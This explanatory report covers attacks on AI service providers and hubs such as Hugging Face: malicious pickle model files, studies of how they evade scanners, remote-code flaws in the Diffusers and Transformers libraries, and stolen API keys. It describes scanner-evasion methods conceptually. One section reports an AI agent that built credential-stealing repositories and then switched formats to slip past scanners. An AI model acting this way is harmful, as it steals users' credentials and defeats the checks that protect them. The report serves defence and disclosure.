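# Detecting and mitigating attacks on AI service providers: monitoring, hardening and vulnerability disclosure

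## What AI service providers run and where they are attacked

AI service providers are companies that store, run or sell access to AI models for customers. Large models need specialised processors (graphics processing units, or GPUs) that are expensive and take skill to maintain, so many organisations that use AI rent them. A provider therefore holds its customers' models, the datasets behind them, the text people type into them and the passwords that connect these things, often on the same machines. An attacker who breaks in can reach many customers at once.

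### Three kinds of provider

A model hub is a public site where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face, which by October 2025 held more than 2 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million small demonstration apps, according to Jiang (2025), writing for the software security company Socket. Hugging Face also runs much of what it stores. In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz studied three of the services that do this. Inference API lets visitors try a model in the browser ("inference" means running a trained model on new input). Inference Endpoints runs a model on dedicated machines for customers who want to build on it, and Spaces hosts the demonstration apps.

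A managed AI platform is a cloud service that trains or runs models for customers on the provider's machines. Examples include Amazon Bedrock, SAP AI Core and Google's Vertex AI, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The customers are mostly businesses, and each is a tenant, meaning that it shares the provider's machines with other customers.

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on their own servers and give the public access through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Customers send text and receive answers, but they have no access to the model file. Each API request includes the customer's API key, a long string of characters that identifies the account to bill, so anyone who copies the key can use the account.

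A company can be more than one of these kinds of provider. Hugging Face, for example, is a hub that also sells a managed platform and routes some requests to other companies' machines. Its *Security & Compliance* page for the routing service refers customers to each of those companies for its data security policy.

### Clusters, credentials and logs

Most of what follows happens on rented cloud computers, and a few pieces of that world recur constantly.

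One physical server can host several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A container is lighter. It packages a program with its own files and its own share of processor and memory, but runs on the same operating system as the other containers on the machine. Kubernetes is an open-source system that many companies use to manage containers, and its *Overview* lists portability and more efficient use of hardware among their benefits. Containers are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are, because they share a kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container and reach everything else on the machine. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* guide notes that operators who run untrusted code often add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine around each workload.

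A cluster is a group of machines, called nodes, that run containers together. The containers are grouped into small bundles called pods, and a set of programs called the control plane decides which node runs each pod. By default, traffic between pods is unencrypted, and every pod can connect to every other pod in the cluster unless someone writes a rule against it. The cluster also stores secrets, which are the passwords and tokens that programs need to reach databases and other services.

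A program that fetches models from storage has to show the storage service a credential. Engineers have often written that credential into the program, where it can stay for years. Cloud companies offer a better way, the metadata service, which is an address inside each cloud machine that provides credentials on request. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* describes these credentials as temporary and frequently replaced, so a thief has less time to use them. However, AWS explains that the service supplies the credentials for any role attached to the machine (a role is a named set of permissions) to the applications that can reach the service. If an outsider controls one of those applications, they can obtain the credentials and use the machine's permissions.

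An audit log records who asked a cloud service or cluster to do what, and when. Kubernetes' *Auditing* page lists what such a log should show, including who started an action, from where, and what it affected. Cloud accounts have their own logs. On Bedrock, for instance, CloudTrail logs calls to the platform, and a customer can set up a separate log of model use that, according to AWS, neither Amazon nor the models' makers can read. A cluster's audit log covers only requests to the control plane, so it doesn't record when a program inside a container reads the files there.

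On their clusters, AI providers run software that older cloud services rarely needed: inference servers, training frameworks, GPU drivers, and vector databases, which search by similarity. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, two Wiz researchers, told a security conference in 2025 that this software gives attackers new ways in, and that AI security is therefore infrastructure security.

### The path of an uploaded model

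Suppose a small company has trained a model and wants to offer it through Hugging Face. An employee uploads the files to a public or private repository, which is a folder with a recorded history, and proves the company's identity with an access token. The employee can also sign the upload with a cryptographic key. The signature shows where the files came from, but signed files can still be harmful.

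Uploading a model to Hugging Face triggers a scan. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page says the company checks every file at each change, which can take a few minutes, and warns users if any file is unsafe. Its *Pickle Scanning* page describes two checks, an antivirus scan and a second scan that lists the outside functions a model file would call as it loads. Neither check necessarily stops the model from running. In 2024 Wiz found that Hugging Face would still run a flagged model on its own machines, because too many people depended on the model's file format for the company to drop it.

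The files then wait in storage until someone wants an answer from the model. At that point the provider sets aside a machine with a GPU, starts a container on it, copies the files in and loads them into memory. When Wiz looked, the container for Inference API was part of a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. The model had therefore landed next to several things its owner had no business with. The node had its own Amazon identity, available through the metadata service, and the cluster held secrets for other programs. (Apps in Spaces take a slightly different route. The provider first builds a container from the customer's recipe and puts it in a container registry, an internal store of ready-to-run containers, which needs access controls of its own.)

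The last step is serving, where the company chooses who may call its model. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation* lists three settings: open to anyone on the internet, open to anyone with a valid Hugging Face token, or reachable only over a private connection inside the cloud. The *Security & Compliance* page for the same product states that Hugging Face keeps logs for 30 days and does not store the contents of requests or the tokens sent with them.

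The underlying machines belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so the provider is also a cloud customer. The company that uploaded the model cannot log in to them, according to Hugging Face's *FAQs*. That is much of the appeal, since Hugging Face advertises on its *Machine Learning At Your Service* page that customers don't have to worry about Kubernetes. It also means that the company cannot inspect a machine if an intruder gets onto it.

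### Why a model counts as a program

A model is a long list of numbers that can't do anything by itself, but the files used to distribute it can run code. The widely used pickle format, for example, stores a model as a series of instructions that Python carries out on loading, and whoever made the file chose those instructions. A repository may also contain Python files that a library runs to set up the model. Datasets can include loading scripts, and an app in Spaces is itself a program.

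A provider that offers to run any customer's model in effect offers to run any customer's code, because, as Wiz wrote, "AI models in practice are actually code." Web hosts have run strangers' programs for decades and built their defences on the assumption that those programs could be hostile. People were slower to make that assumption about models, partly because they tend to think of a model as something that only takes in text and gives out text. Wiz advised users to treat an untrusted model exactly as they would treat untrusted code in their own software.

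A provider can try to recognise harmful files before they load, or refuse file formats that carry code. It can also accept that some harmful code will run, and set up the machine so that the code can't reach anything worth stealing.

### Who is responsible for what

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under the shared responsibility model. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a provider must secure more of the system when it runs more of it, but the customer is always responsible for its own data, user accounts, staff devices and settings. For AI, Microsoft adds three layers: the platform that hosts the model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application.

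NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the operator of a service "ultimately responsible" for keeping tenants (its customers) strictly isolated from one another, while each tenant controls which of its own people have access. This division seems right, since no tenant can inspect the isolation from outside its own environment.

At other providers, how security responsibility is divided with the customer depends on the kind of provider. The model hub Hugging Face scans uploads but warns that its pickle scan is not foolproof, and tells users that they are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. Customers of managed platforms have more to configure. According to AWS's *Data protection* page for Bedrock, Amazon protects the underlying infrastructure, while the customer controls its own content and the security settings of the services it uses. Google Cloud likewise expects customers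 to monitor their own applications for security incidents and report them to Google where necessary.

The provider does the most security work when it offers a ready-made model service. Microsoft lists securing the model's hosting environment and supplying built-in safeguards, such as content filters, as the provider's responsibilities. The customer decides who may use the service and what data to share with it, and must guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The customer is always responsible for accounts and access, so an API key exposed in public code is the customer's mistake under this division. But the resulting unusual traffic reaches the provider's servers, and the provider may be the first to see it.

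In these documents, each vendor describes its own products. They are less useful for flaws that span several layers or depend partly on what a user does. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) argued in April that it was still unclear who has to fix such flaws in AI systems, and called for a common model like the one eventually adopted in cloud computing.

### Four routes of attack

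Attackers reach providers through uploaded files, shared machines, stolen keys and the public interface.

An uploaded file gives an attacker a way to run code on the provider's machines. The attacker usually wants credentials next, because a machine that processes uploads is seldom valuable in itself. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face started with a malicious dataset and reached internal data and service credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

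Attackers target shared machines because they hold other tenants' property. The attacker may be a paying customer in good standing who looks for a gap in tenant isolation. Wiz researchers broke into three providers to test them. One of the researchers, Hillai Ben-Sasson, said in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) that the team had reached millions of confidential models, datasets and pieces of code, some of which could sell for millions of dollars.

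A thief with a working key can get in without exploiting a flaw in the provider's systems. Thieves usually want computing power, so they run an expensive model and leave the key's owner with the bill. This is called LLMjacking. Keys can also give access to stored data. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes attackers who break into one software vendor, collect the keys and access tokens they find there, and use them to get into the systems of the vendor's customers.

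Providers have to keep the public interface open because it is their product. Some attackers use it to copy the model by asking it many questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Kutscher counts these "distillation attacks" as a threat to intellectual property. Other attackers want users' conversations. Even when a conversation is encrypted, the timing and size of its messages can reveal something about its content. This kind of leak is called a side channel.

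An intruder can combine routes, and a file that steals a key has already used two of them.

### Prevention, detection and response

The US standards agency NIST (2024) sorts security work into six functions, three of which come up often in this report. Protection, or prevention, covers safeguards put in place before an attack, such as limits on what each account can access. Detection means finding and analysing possible attacks. Once an attack is found, response means containing the intruder, preserving the evidence and telling those affected. For an AI service provider, response often involves cancelling credentials and rebuilding machines.

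A measure can help with one of these but not the others. For instance, short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them but do not reveal the theft.

One of the two standard measures of detection quality is the false positive rate. NIST's *False Positive* entry covers both harmless content wrongly marked as malicious, the usual problem with file scanners, and harmless activity wrongly marked as malicious, the usual problem with monitoring. A scanner that wrongly flagged one harmless model in a hundred would put warnings on about 20,000 of the 2 million models on Hugging Face, and users would soon learn to ignore them. A less sensitive scanner would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks.

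The other measure is time to detect, which incident responders often report as dwell time, or how long an intruder was inside before anyone noticed. Kutscher reports that the median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. These figures cover every industry but only the incidents Mandiant investigated, so AI providers may do better or worse.

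Dwell time also determines how long providers need to keep logs. Kutscher warns that the common 90-day limit is too short for the slowest intrusions, some of which have lasted nearly 400 days. An investigator with only 30 days of logs, the period Hugging Face gives for Inference Endpoints, could not trace even a 122-day intrusion back to its start.

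## Screening uploaded models for malicious code

Kellas, Li and colleagues report in *PICKLEBALL* (2025) that almost all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face are pickle files. Model scanners, which inspect model files for harmful code, therefore concentrate on pickle.

### How a pickle file rebuilds an object

A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows step by step to rebuild a saved object. Python keeps the intermediate results on a stack, where each instruction puts something on top or takes something off. Some instructions only add a number or a piece of text. After the last instruction, the object on top of the stack is the finished result.

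A model also contains objects whose types are defined by a machine learning library, and Python can't rebuild those from numbers and text alone. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library that keeps a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in a separate file. Python has to call the library's own function to read that file and restore the weights. Pickle lets the library's programmer choose the function that rebuilds an object, and it records the function's name and arguments in the pickle file. When Python loads the pickle file, one instruction imports the function and puts it on the stack, others add the arguments, and another calls the function and leaves the result on the stack.

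The pickle format doesn't restrict which functions a file can name. Someone who writes a pickle file by hand can name a function that starts another program, and Python will call it while loading the model. A pickle file can't contain new functions, as Hugging Face points out, so it can only refer to functions already on the machine. But Python comes with a function that runs any text as code, and the attacker can supply the text as an argument. Security researchers have warned about this since at least 2011.

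Pickle is still common because it can save almost any Python object with no extra work, and because PyTorch, a leading library for building models, adopted it in 2018. Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads at ten points over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle file. Repositories that offered models only in pickle format had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

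### From file to verdict

A typical scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and notes every function the file would import. A PyTorch model is usually a zip archive with a pickle file inside, so the scanner unpacks the archive first. In an ordinary model, the imports are mostly functions for rebuilding arrays of numbers. The scanner compares the function names with a list and gives a verdict, such as safe, suspicious or unsafe.

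A denylist is a list of functions known to be dangerous, and the scanner flags any file that uses one. Few honest publishers have their files flagged. However, an attacker needs only one dangerous function that the list's makers missed, and Python's libraries contain many, because programmers often wrap a dangerous function in a more convenient one with a different name.

An allowlist contains functions known to be safe, and the scanner flags everything else. This catches functions that nobody has yet identified as dangerous, but it also flags many harmless ones. Each machine learning library needs its own functions and adds more with new releases, so a general allowlist is always somewhat out of date.

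Hugging Face's pickle scan uses both kinds of list. When a function is on neither, the site shows its name and leaves the user to judge whether it is safe. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, doubt that users can judge this well. Many harmless models import unlisted functions, so people get used to the warnings, and some dangerous functions have harmless-sounding names.

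Other scanners, such as the research tool ModelTracer, load the file on an isolated machine and record its system calls (requests to the operating system). This method doesn't depend on function names, but it still needs a list of suspicious system calls. It also takes more computing power than reading the file, and a malicious file may not run its harmful code if it detects the test machine.

The software security company JFrog adds another check to reduce false alarms. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that its scanners flag models that run code on loading, and a verification system then examines whether that code is malicious. JFrog claimed in 2025 that its method removes 96% of the false alarms on Hugging Face. As an example, it cited a harmless test file that Hugging Face had marked unsafe, even though the file's name included a notice that any detection would be a false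 positive.

### What the hubs run and what users see

Hugging Face shows results from five scanners. One is its own pickle scan, which is related to PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face helps to develop. Another is ClamAV, a free antivirus program maintained by Cisco researchers. Hugging Face's older documentation warned that ClamAV did not cover pickle attacks, but Cisco has since extended it to threats in AI models and uses it to scan all public files on the site.

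The other three come from partners. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, arrived in October 2024 and also looks for harmful code in other formats, such as those of the Keras library. Guardian had gained four new detection modules by the time Protect AI published *4M Models Scanned*. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, it also uses reports from bounty hunters, outside researchers whom Protect AI pays for finding flaws. JFrog's scanner followed in 2025. Since October of that year, file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines.

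Other hubs do less screening. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) uploaded harmful test models to three of them. OpenCSG's scanner, Gentel, never scanned the upload, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for model files.

Hugging Face puts a general warning on a repository with an unsafe file. It also gives each scanned file a badge and lists the functions that each pickle file imports, highlighting suspicious ones. Hugging Face says that if a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed. Protect AI pointed out in 2024 that these warnings appeared only on the website, so an engineer who loaded the model from a program, as most do, did not see them. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the same period, reported that in most cases Hugging Face flagged a problem but left the model on the site, where it could still be downloaded.

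Publishers can have trouble getting a wrong warning removed. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the publisher of a model that rates the severity of software flaws reported a warning on its repositories and asked how to appeal. The person who replied didn't know the procedure and suggested the email address in the documentation. Scanners can also give different results for the same model. JFrog tells customers in its documentation that Hugging Face may flag a model that JFrog considers safe, and the reverse.

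### How files get past scanners

Liu and colleagues tried to map the ways a malicious pickle file can escape detection. They tested the open-source scanners PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's pickle scan, and Protect AI's online service.

The researchers first tested whether scanners could unpack model files. Machine learning libraries accept compressed files, archives inside other archives, and old formats that they no longer write. A scanner that can't open one of these can't check the pickle file inside. The researchers searched five widely used libraries for every path from an official loading function to pickle, and found 22. They then put the same easily recognised command into a file for each path, so that any miss would be due to the packaging. Nineteen of the 22 files got past all four scanners. Protect AI's service did best, but it handled only three, and not all of those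 completely.

Liu and colleagues found nine kinds of error that a deliberately malformed file could trigger in a scanner or in the software it uses to open archives. Seven of the nine let a file get past all four scanners. Treating any file the scanner can't read as unsafe would close this gap but cause some false alarms about damaged files. That would be safer than leaving the file without a badge, since users may take a missing badge to mean the scan hasn't finished.

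The lists had the largest gaps. The researchers analysed Python's built-in libraries and three popular add-ons, using a language model to identify functions an attacker could misuse. With some manual work, they found 133. About half could run arbitrary code, and most of the others could read or write files. The best scanner, again Protect AI's, missed 89% of the 133, and the other scanners missed nearly all of them. This result slightly understates how useful Hugging Face's scan is, because it would still have shown users the names of the unlisted functions.

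Protect AI accepted some of the reports, updated its online scanner and paid the researchers $6,000. More than 40 reports were still under review when the researchers published. Among the library makers, the Keras team fixed the loading path reported to it, while the team behind TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, said that its path was an intentional feature. NVIDIA fixed one path in its NeMo library but postponed work on another for a year because it could not fix that path "without rendering the application unusable." Scanner developers have to add detection for each path that library makers leave open.

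Denylist updates have been slow. Pradhan and colleagues later tested a newer version of PickleScan on 57 files built from functions in the 2025 study, and it caught seven. ModelScan caught none, while two tools that use allowlists caught all 57.

Attackers have found such gaps too. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had got past Hugging Face's scan. Zanki, the researcher who reported them, said denylists can't keep up with new threats.

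### Detection rates in ShadowPickle

Pradhan and colleagues studied a different weakness in July 2026. A scanner examines the model file, but the file may call a function whose code is stored elsewhere. The team built three attacks that exploit this. In the first, the function belongs to an obscure public Python package that the user has to install. In the second, it is in a separate file that the user downloads with the model. In the third, the user installs an altered copy of a standard Python module, and the model calls a function whose name is on most allowlists.

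The PickleBench benchmark measures detection using 3,000 malicious files, made by adding harmful code to 1,000 popular text-generation models from Hugging Face in each of three ways. Each file was tested to confirm that it still loaded and that the harmful code worked. The comparison set was the 3,000 most liked models in the same category, which were assumed to be harmless.

The five tools tested included Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how Fickling can enforce an allowlist of safe imports when a file loads. Another of the five was PyTorch's weights-only loader, which refuses to load a file that calls functions outside a short allowlist and is not strictly a scanner.

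| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 3,000) | Harmless files flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Denylist | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Allowlist | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the file load | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling flagged every malicious model but also 94% of the harmless ones, so its warnings are of little use. Most of these false alarms came from functions on PyTorch's allowlist, which means Fickling's own list of allowed functions was too short. After the researchers modified Fickling, most of the harmless models moved from "likely unsafe" to "suspicious", but a cautious user might treat the two ratings in much the same way.

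The weights-only loader caught every file that used an obscure package or a separate file, but only 39 of the 1,000 that used an altered standard module. An allowlist of names offers little protection if someone has replaced the code behind a name. Adding a check for tampering with the Python installation improved the loader's combined score for detection and false alarms by 19%.

ModelTracer had the best balance, catching 89% of the malicious files with no false alarms. But it was less consistent in a small follow-up test with more evasive files. In two of the three versions of the attack, it missed the files that behaved differently on a virtual machine.

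The researchers could not upload thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face, so they tested its five scanners with a few examples. The pickle scan marked both the version with an obscure package and the version with a separate file as suspicious, because the functions were not on its allowlist. The other four scanners flagged neither. No scanner flagged the version with the altered module.

The researchers designed these files to defeat scanners, so the detection rates can't be generalized to everything on a hub. The attacks also require the user to install or download something extra, and two of the three versions work only if the user switches off PyTorch's protection. Some legitimate libraries require both steps, though, so the request might not seem strange. The low false alarm rates also call for some caution, because the researchers had checked that Hugging Face's scanners did not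 flag the harmless models. One of those scanners is closely related to PickleScan, so PickleScan was unlikely to flag them either.

### False alarms on a large hub

Even a small false alarm rate causes trouble when nearly all files are harmless. Suppose that a hub receives one million uploads, of which 100 are malicious, and that its scanner catches 60% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

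The scanner catches 60 of the 100 malicious files and flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. Only 60 of the roughly 5,060 warnings are correct, or about one in 84, so users who ignored every warning would be right almost 99% of the time. If checking a warning took ten minutes, the staff would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

A file without a warning has about a one in 25,000 chance of being malicious, compared with one in 10,000 for an average upload.

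In this example, reducing false alarms would help more than catching a few extra malicious files. If JFrog's 96% figure held here, false alarms would fall from 5,000 to 200, and nearly one warning in four would be correct. If a scanner caught all 100 malicious files but still raised 5,000 false alarms, only one warning in 51 would be correct.

The invented share of malicious files is close to one real measurement. Pradhan and colleagues cite an earlier scan of roughly 760,000 Hugging Face models that found 91 malicious ones, about one in 8,400. The true share is probably higher, because that scan must have missed some.

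Tests on a few thousand files can't show whether a scanner is accurate enough for a hub of this size. ModelTracer raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless models, but a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05% would have about a one in five chance of getting the same result by luck. At that rate, a million uploads would produce 500 false alarms. Deleting flagged files automatically is therefore risky, so a hub has reason to show warnings instead.

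### A separate allowlist for each library

Kellas and colleagues tried to make allowlists more accurate with PickleBall, a tool that analyses the source code of the library that produced a model. It identifies the types of object the library's models can contain and the functions Python needs to restore them, and uses the results as an allowlist for that library alone. When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and blocks any function not on the list.

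The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. It loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, blocked all the malicious ones, and added about 2.6% to loading time. PyTorch's weights-only loader loaded 22% fewer of the harmless models.

PickleBall still blocked about 50 of the 252 harmless models. That is a high failure rate for a tool that stops models from loading, because frustrated users may turn it off. Library makers have already done something similar with PyTorch's weights-only loader. The makers of Flair, for example, switched the protection off in their own code so that their models would load. Kellas and colleagues found that the loader would refuse at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 popular repositories they examined that offered only pickle files.

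New attacks might also get past PickleBall, even though it stopped all 84 malicious files in its test. An attacker could try to do harm by combining functions the allowlist permits, but this is harder than calling any function at will. Pradhan and colleagues did not include PickleBall in their benchmark, so its performance against an altered standard module is unknown. They left it out because someone has to supply the library's source code and the name of the model type, which is impractical for millions of models. It seems better suited to a company that uses a few libraries than to a hub.

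### What safetensors protects

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the model's weights as plain numbers, with a short description of how to arrange them, and the loading program copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a file can't make Python run anything, and a scanner has no list of functions to check. The loading program could still contain a mistake, which is a reason to have outsiders examine it. Trail of Bits audited safetensors in a project with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Stability AI.

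Storing a model's weights as safetensors removes the risk of pickle from the weights, provided that the user loads the safetensors file. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file in the repository for people with older software. According to Kellas and colleagues, repositories that offered both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025, far more than those that offered only pickle.

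Conversion carries a risk too, because a service that converts a pickle file normally has to load it. Hugging Face runs a bot that offers to convert users' models. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious PyTorch model could let an attacker impersonate this bot and propose changes to other people's repositories. Publishers who trusted the bot might have accepted them.

Safetensors also doesn't protect against malicious code in a repository's other files, such as Python code that a library runs when it loads the model. HiddenLayer's *Malware found in trending Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (May 2026) described a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. A Python script that users were supposed to run installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers. The repository was among the most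 popular on the site, with more than 200,000 downloads, before Hugging Face removed it.

### An AI agent publishes malicious repositories

On November 24, 2026, JFrog's *The Agent That Robbed Itself* reported that an AI agent had built malicious repositories on Hugging Face and tested them itself. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the case in detail. The agent was ARTEX, a tool that carries out attacks using a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

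A new account published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model. The repository held code, in both Python files and two pickle files, for stealing credentials from the machine that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the code on its own machine as a test. The code worked and sent the agent's own API key, database password and list of tasks to Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers could read them.

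Five hours later, the same account published another model under a new name. It had no weights, so there was no pickle file to scan, and the harmful code was in the repository's Python files. Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The model appeared to target a particular kind of system for serving models to users, which suggests the attacker was interested in AI service providers as well as individual users.

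Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone other than the agent had lost credentials. Quick removal limited the harm in this case, even though the scanners had missed one repository. But the agent took only hours to switch from pickle files to a version that pickle scanners could not detect.

Some attackers use the hub only to send visitors to malware hosted elsewhere. JFrog found 3,501 pages in Hugging Face's Spaces that advertised cheats for the game platform Roblox. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the pages led visitors through GitHub to an outside website, which tricked them into installing a program that stole passwords. Hugging Face disabled the pages after JFrog reported them. A model scanner would not have helped, since the harmful program was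 never on Hugging Face.

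## Loading models without running a stranger's code

Scanners check files on the hub, but the code in a repository runs later, on the machine that loads the model. That machine usually loads the model with a library such as Transformers, which mainly handles text models, or Diffusers, which handles models that generate images, video and audio. Hugging Face maintains both libraries.

### What a library does when it loads a model

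An engineer can load a model with one line of code that names its repository. *FaceHugger*, by Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran, describes what the Diffusers library does next. The library first downloads a configuration file, a short text file that lists the model's parts. An image generator, for example, has one part that breaks up the user's text and another that turns the model's numbers into pixels. For each part, the file names a class, which is the Python code that builds it. The library then downloads the other files, finds and runs the code for each class, and loads the weights.

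Most models need only the classes that come with the library. A new kind of model needs new classes, which its developer supplies as Python files in the repository beside the weights. These files are called remote code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%, including those of well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. On two much smaller hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, every repository had custom code.

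Remote code runs with the permissions of whoever loads the model, so it can read that person's files and passwords. Hugging Face therefore added a setting called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. If a model needs remote code and the setting is off, the library stops and shows a link to the code. The user can read it, turn the setting on and try again. As long as the setting stays off, users expect that no Python code from a repository will run. (Code inside a pickle file is a separate problem, with its own protections.)

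This setting matters a lot because model scanners mostly ignore Python files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners on the repositories with custom code, and none flagged anything in the files that run when a model loads. A search for known malware patterns also found no clear evidence of malware.

Many developers misunderstand the setting. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 online discussions about it and its PyTorch Hub equivalent. Some developers believed turning the setting on only let the library read descriptive data about the model. Others confused it with choosing a version of the model.

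### How Diffusers ran code without permission

Before version 0.38.0 of Diffusers, a repository's code could run even with trust_remote_code off. The library checked the setting while it downloaded the model, then reread the configuration from the downloaded copy to decide which Python files to run, without checking the setting again. An attacker only had to make the second step select code that the first had not detected.

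Three CVEs cover five ways of doing this. In CVE-2026-44827, the two steps used different rules to recognise custom code, so the library could run a file that the check had missed.

CVE-2026-45804 arose because Diffusers fetched a repository's configuration in one request and the rest of its files in another. If the publisher changed the repository between the two requests, the library would check a harmless version and run a harmful one. In Zafran's tests the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, too short to target a particular user. But the owner of a popular repository could keep switching to a harmful version and back until a switch happened between the two requests for some downloads. Users who already had all the files were safe, because the library never made the second request.

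A GitHub user called Vancir reported the other three variants, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. In one, someone combined a model from one repository with custom code from another, and Diffusers checked only the first repository. In the other two, someone loaded a model from a folder on their own computer, so Diffusers skipped the download step, which included the check.

A program has a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw if something it checks can change before it is used. Zaban and Shani apply the name to all five variants, but it fits the timing flaw best. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), Vancir's three variants worked because the check was in the download function, which some routes to the code bypassed. Closing the 0.3-second gap would not have stopped them.

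Hugging Face's fix moved the check to the point where Diffusers loads a Python file. Every route passes through that point, whether the file comes from the hub, a second repository or a local folder. The library also can't choose a different file after the check. Developers who add another way to load models won't have to remember to add another check.

Zaban and Shani reported the first two flaws on March 19, 2026. Hugging Face released the fix 43 days later, on May 1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, although the researchers' own timeline gives April 30. They published their full account on July 27, so users of Diffusers, which has about seven million downloads a month, had almost three months to upgrade first. Official notices came out at different times. GitLab's entry on Vancir's variants dates from May 7. The researchers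 say the CVE for the timing flaw came out on May 20, while OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives July 15.

The researchers found a similar timing flaw in Transformers that affects people who have turned on trust_remote_code. Transformers may fetch a newer version of the code than the one that matches the configuration it has just read. It prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw.

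### How a configuration file ran code in Transformers

Another flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, let a configuration file trigger code execution even when trust_remote_code was off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how three design decisions combined to cause it.

Transformers copied almost every entry in a model's configuration file into its own settings, including internal settings that outsiders were never meant to control. One of these selected the code for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate words to each other. Transformers could download faster versions of that code from Hugging Face and run them without asking the user. An attacker could therefore publish a model whose configuration pointed to harmful code in another repository, and the model would load normally, with no warning.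 Hugging Face's developers had protected the public version of the attention setting but missed the internal one.

Pluto Security traced the flaw to a change in version 4.56.0, released in August 2025. The flaw affected every version from then until 5.3.0, but only on machines with the optional kernels package installed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, which seems too broad because the dangerous code path did not exist before 4.56.0.

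Pluto Security estimates that people and automated systems downloaded the vulnerable versions of Transformers 232 million times in 27 weeks. Far fewer machines were at risk, because automated systems often download the same library repeatedly and the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period, less than 1% of the Transformers figure. Pluto Security replies that the package is common on GPU servers, which are the most valuable targets because they often hold cloud credentials.

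Hugging Face released Transformers 5.3.0 on March 4, 2026, within ten days of the report. This version ignores two internal entries in configuration files. It also requires trust_remote_code before running attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection, so here too the check happens where the code loads. The list of ignored entries is a denylist, with the same weakness as a scanner's denylist, and Pluto Security recommends an allowlist instead.

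Users had little reason to update quickly, because the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine fixes, and the CVE came out on May 24, 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

PyTorch had a comparable failure in 2025. Its weights-only loader is supposed to refuse harmful pickle files, but a flaw let a specially made file run code. Pluto Security concludes that models should be treated as code regardless of the settings used.

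### Pinning an exact revision

Libraries normally load the newest version, or revision, of a Hugging Face repository, but a user can pin a specific revision by giving its identifier. If someone later steals the publisher's password and adds harmful code, the user still gets the files from the pinned revision. Pinning would also have prevented the timing attack on Diffusers, because both requests would have fetched the same revision.

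*Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) reports that only 47 (12%) of 401 open-source applications that used models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub specified a version. The code dates from February 2024, so the share may have changed.

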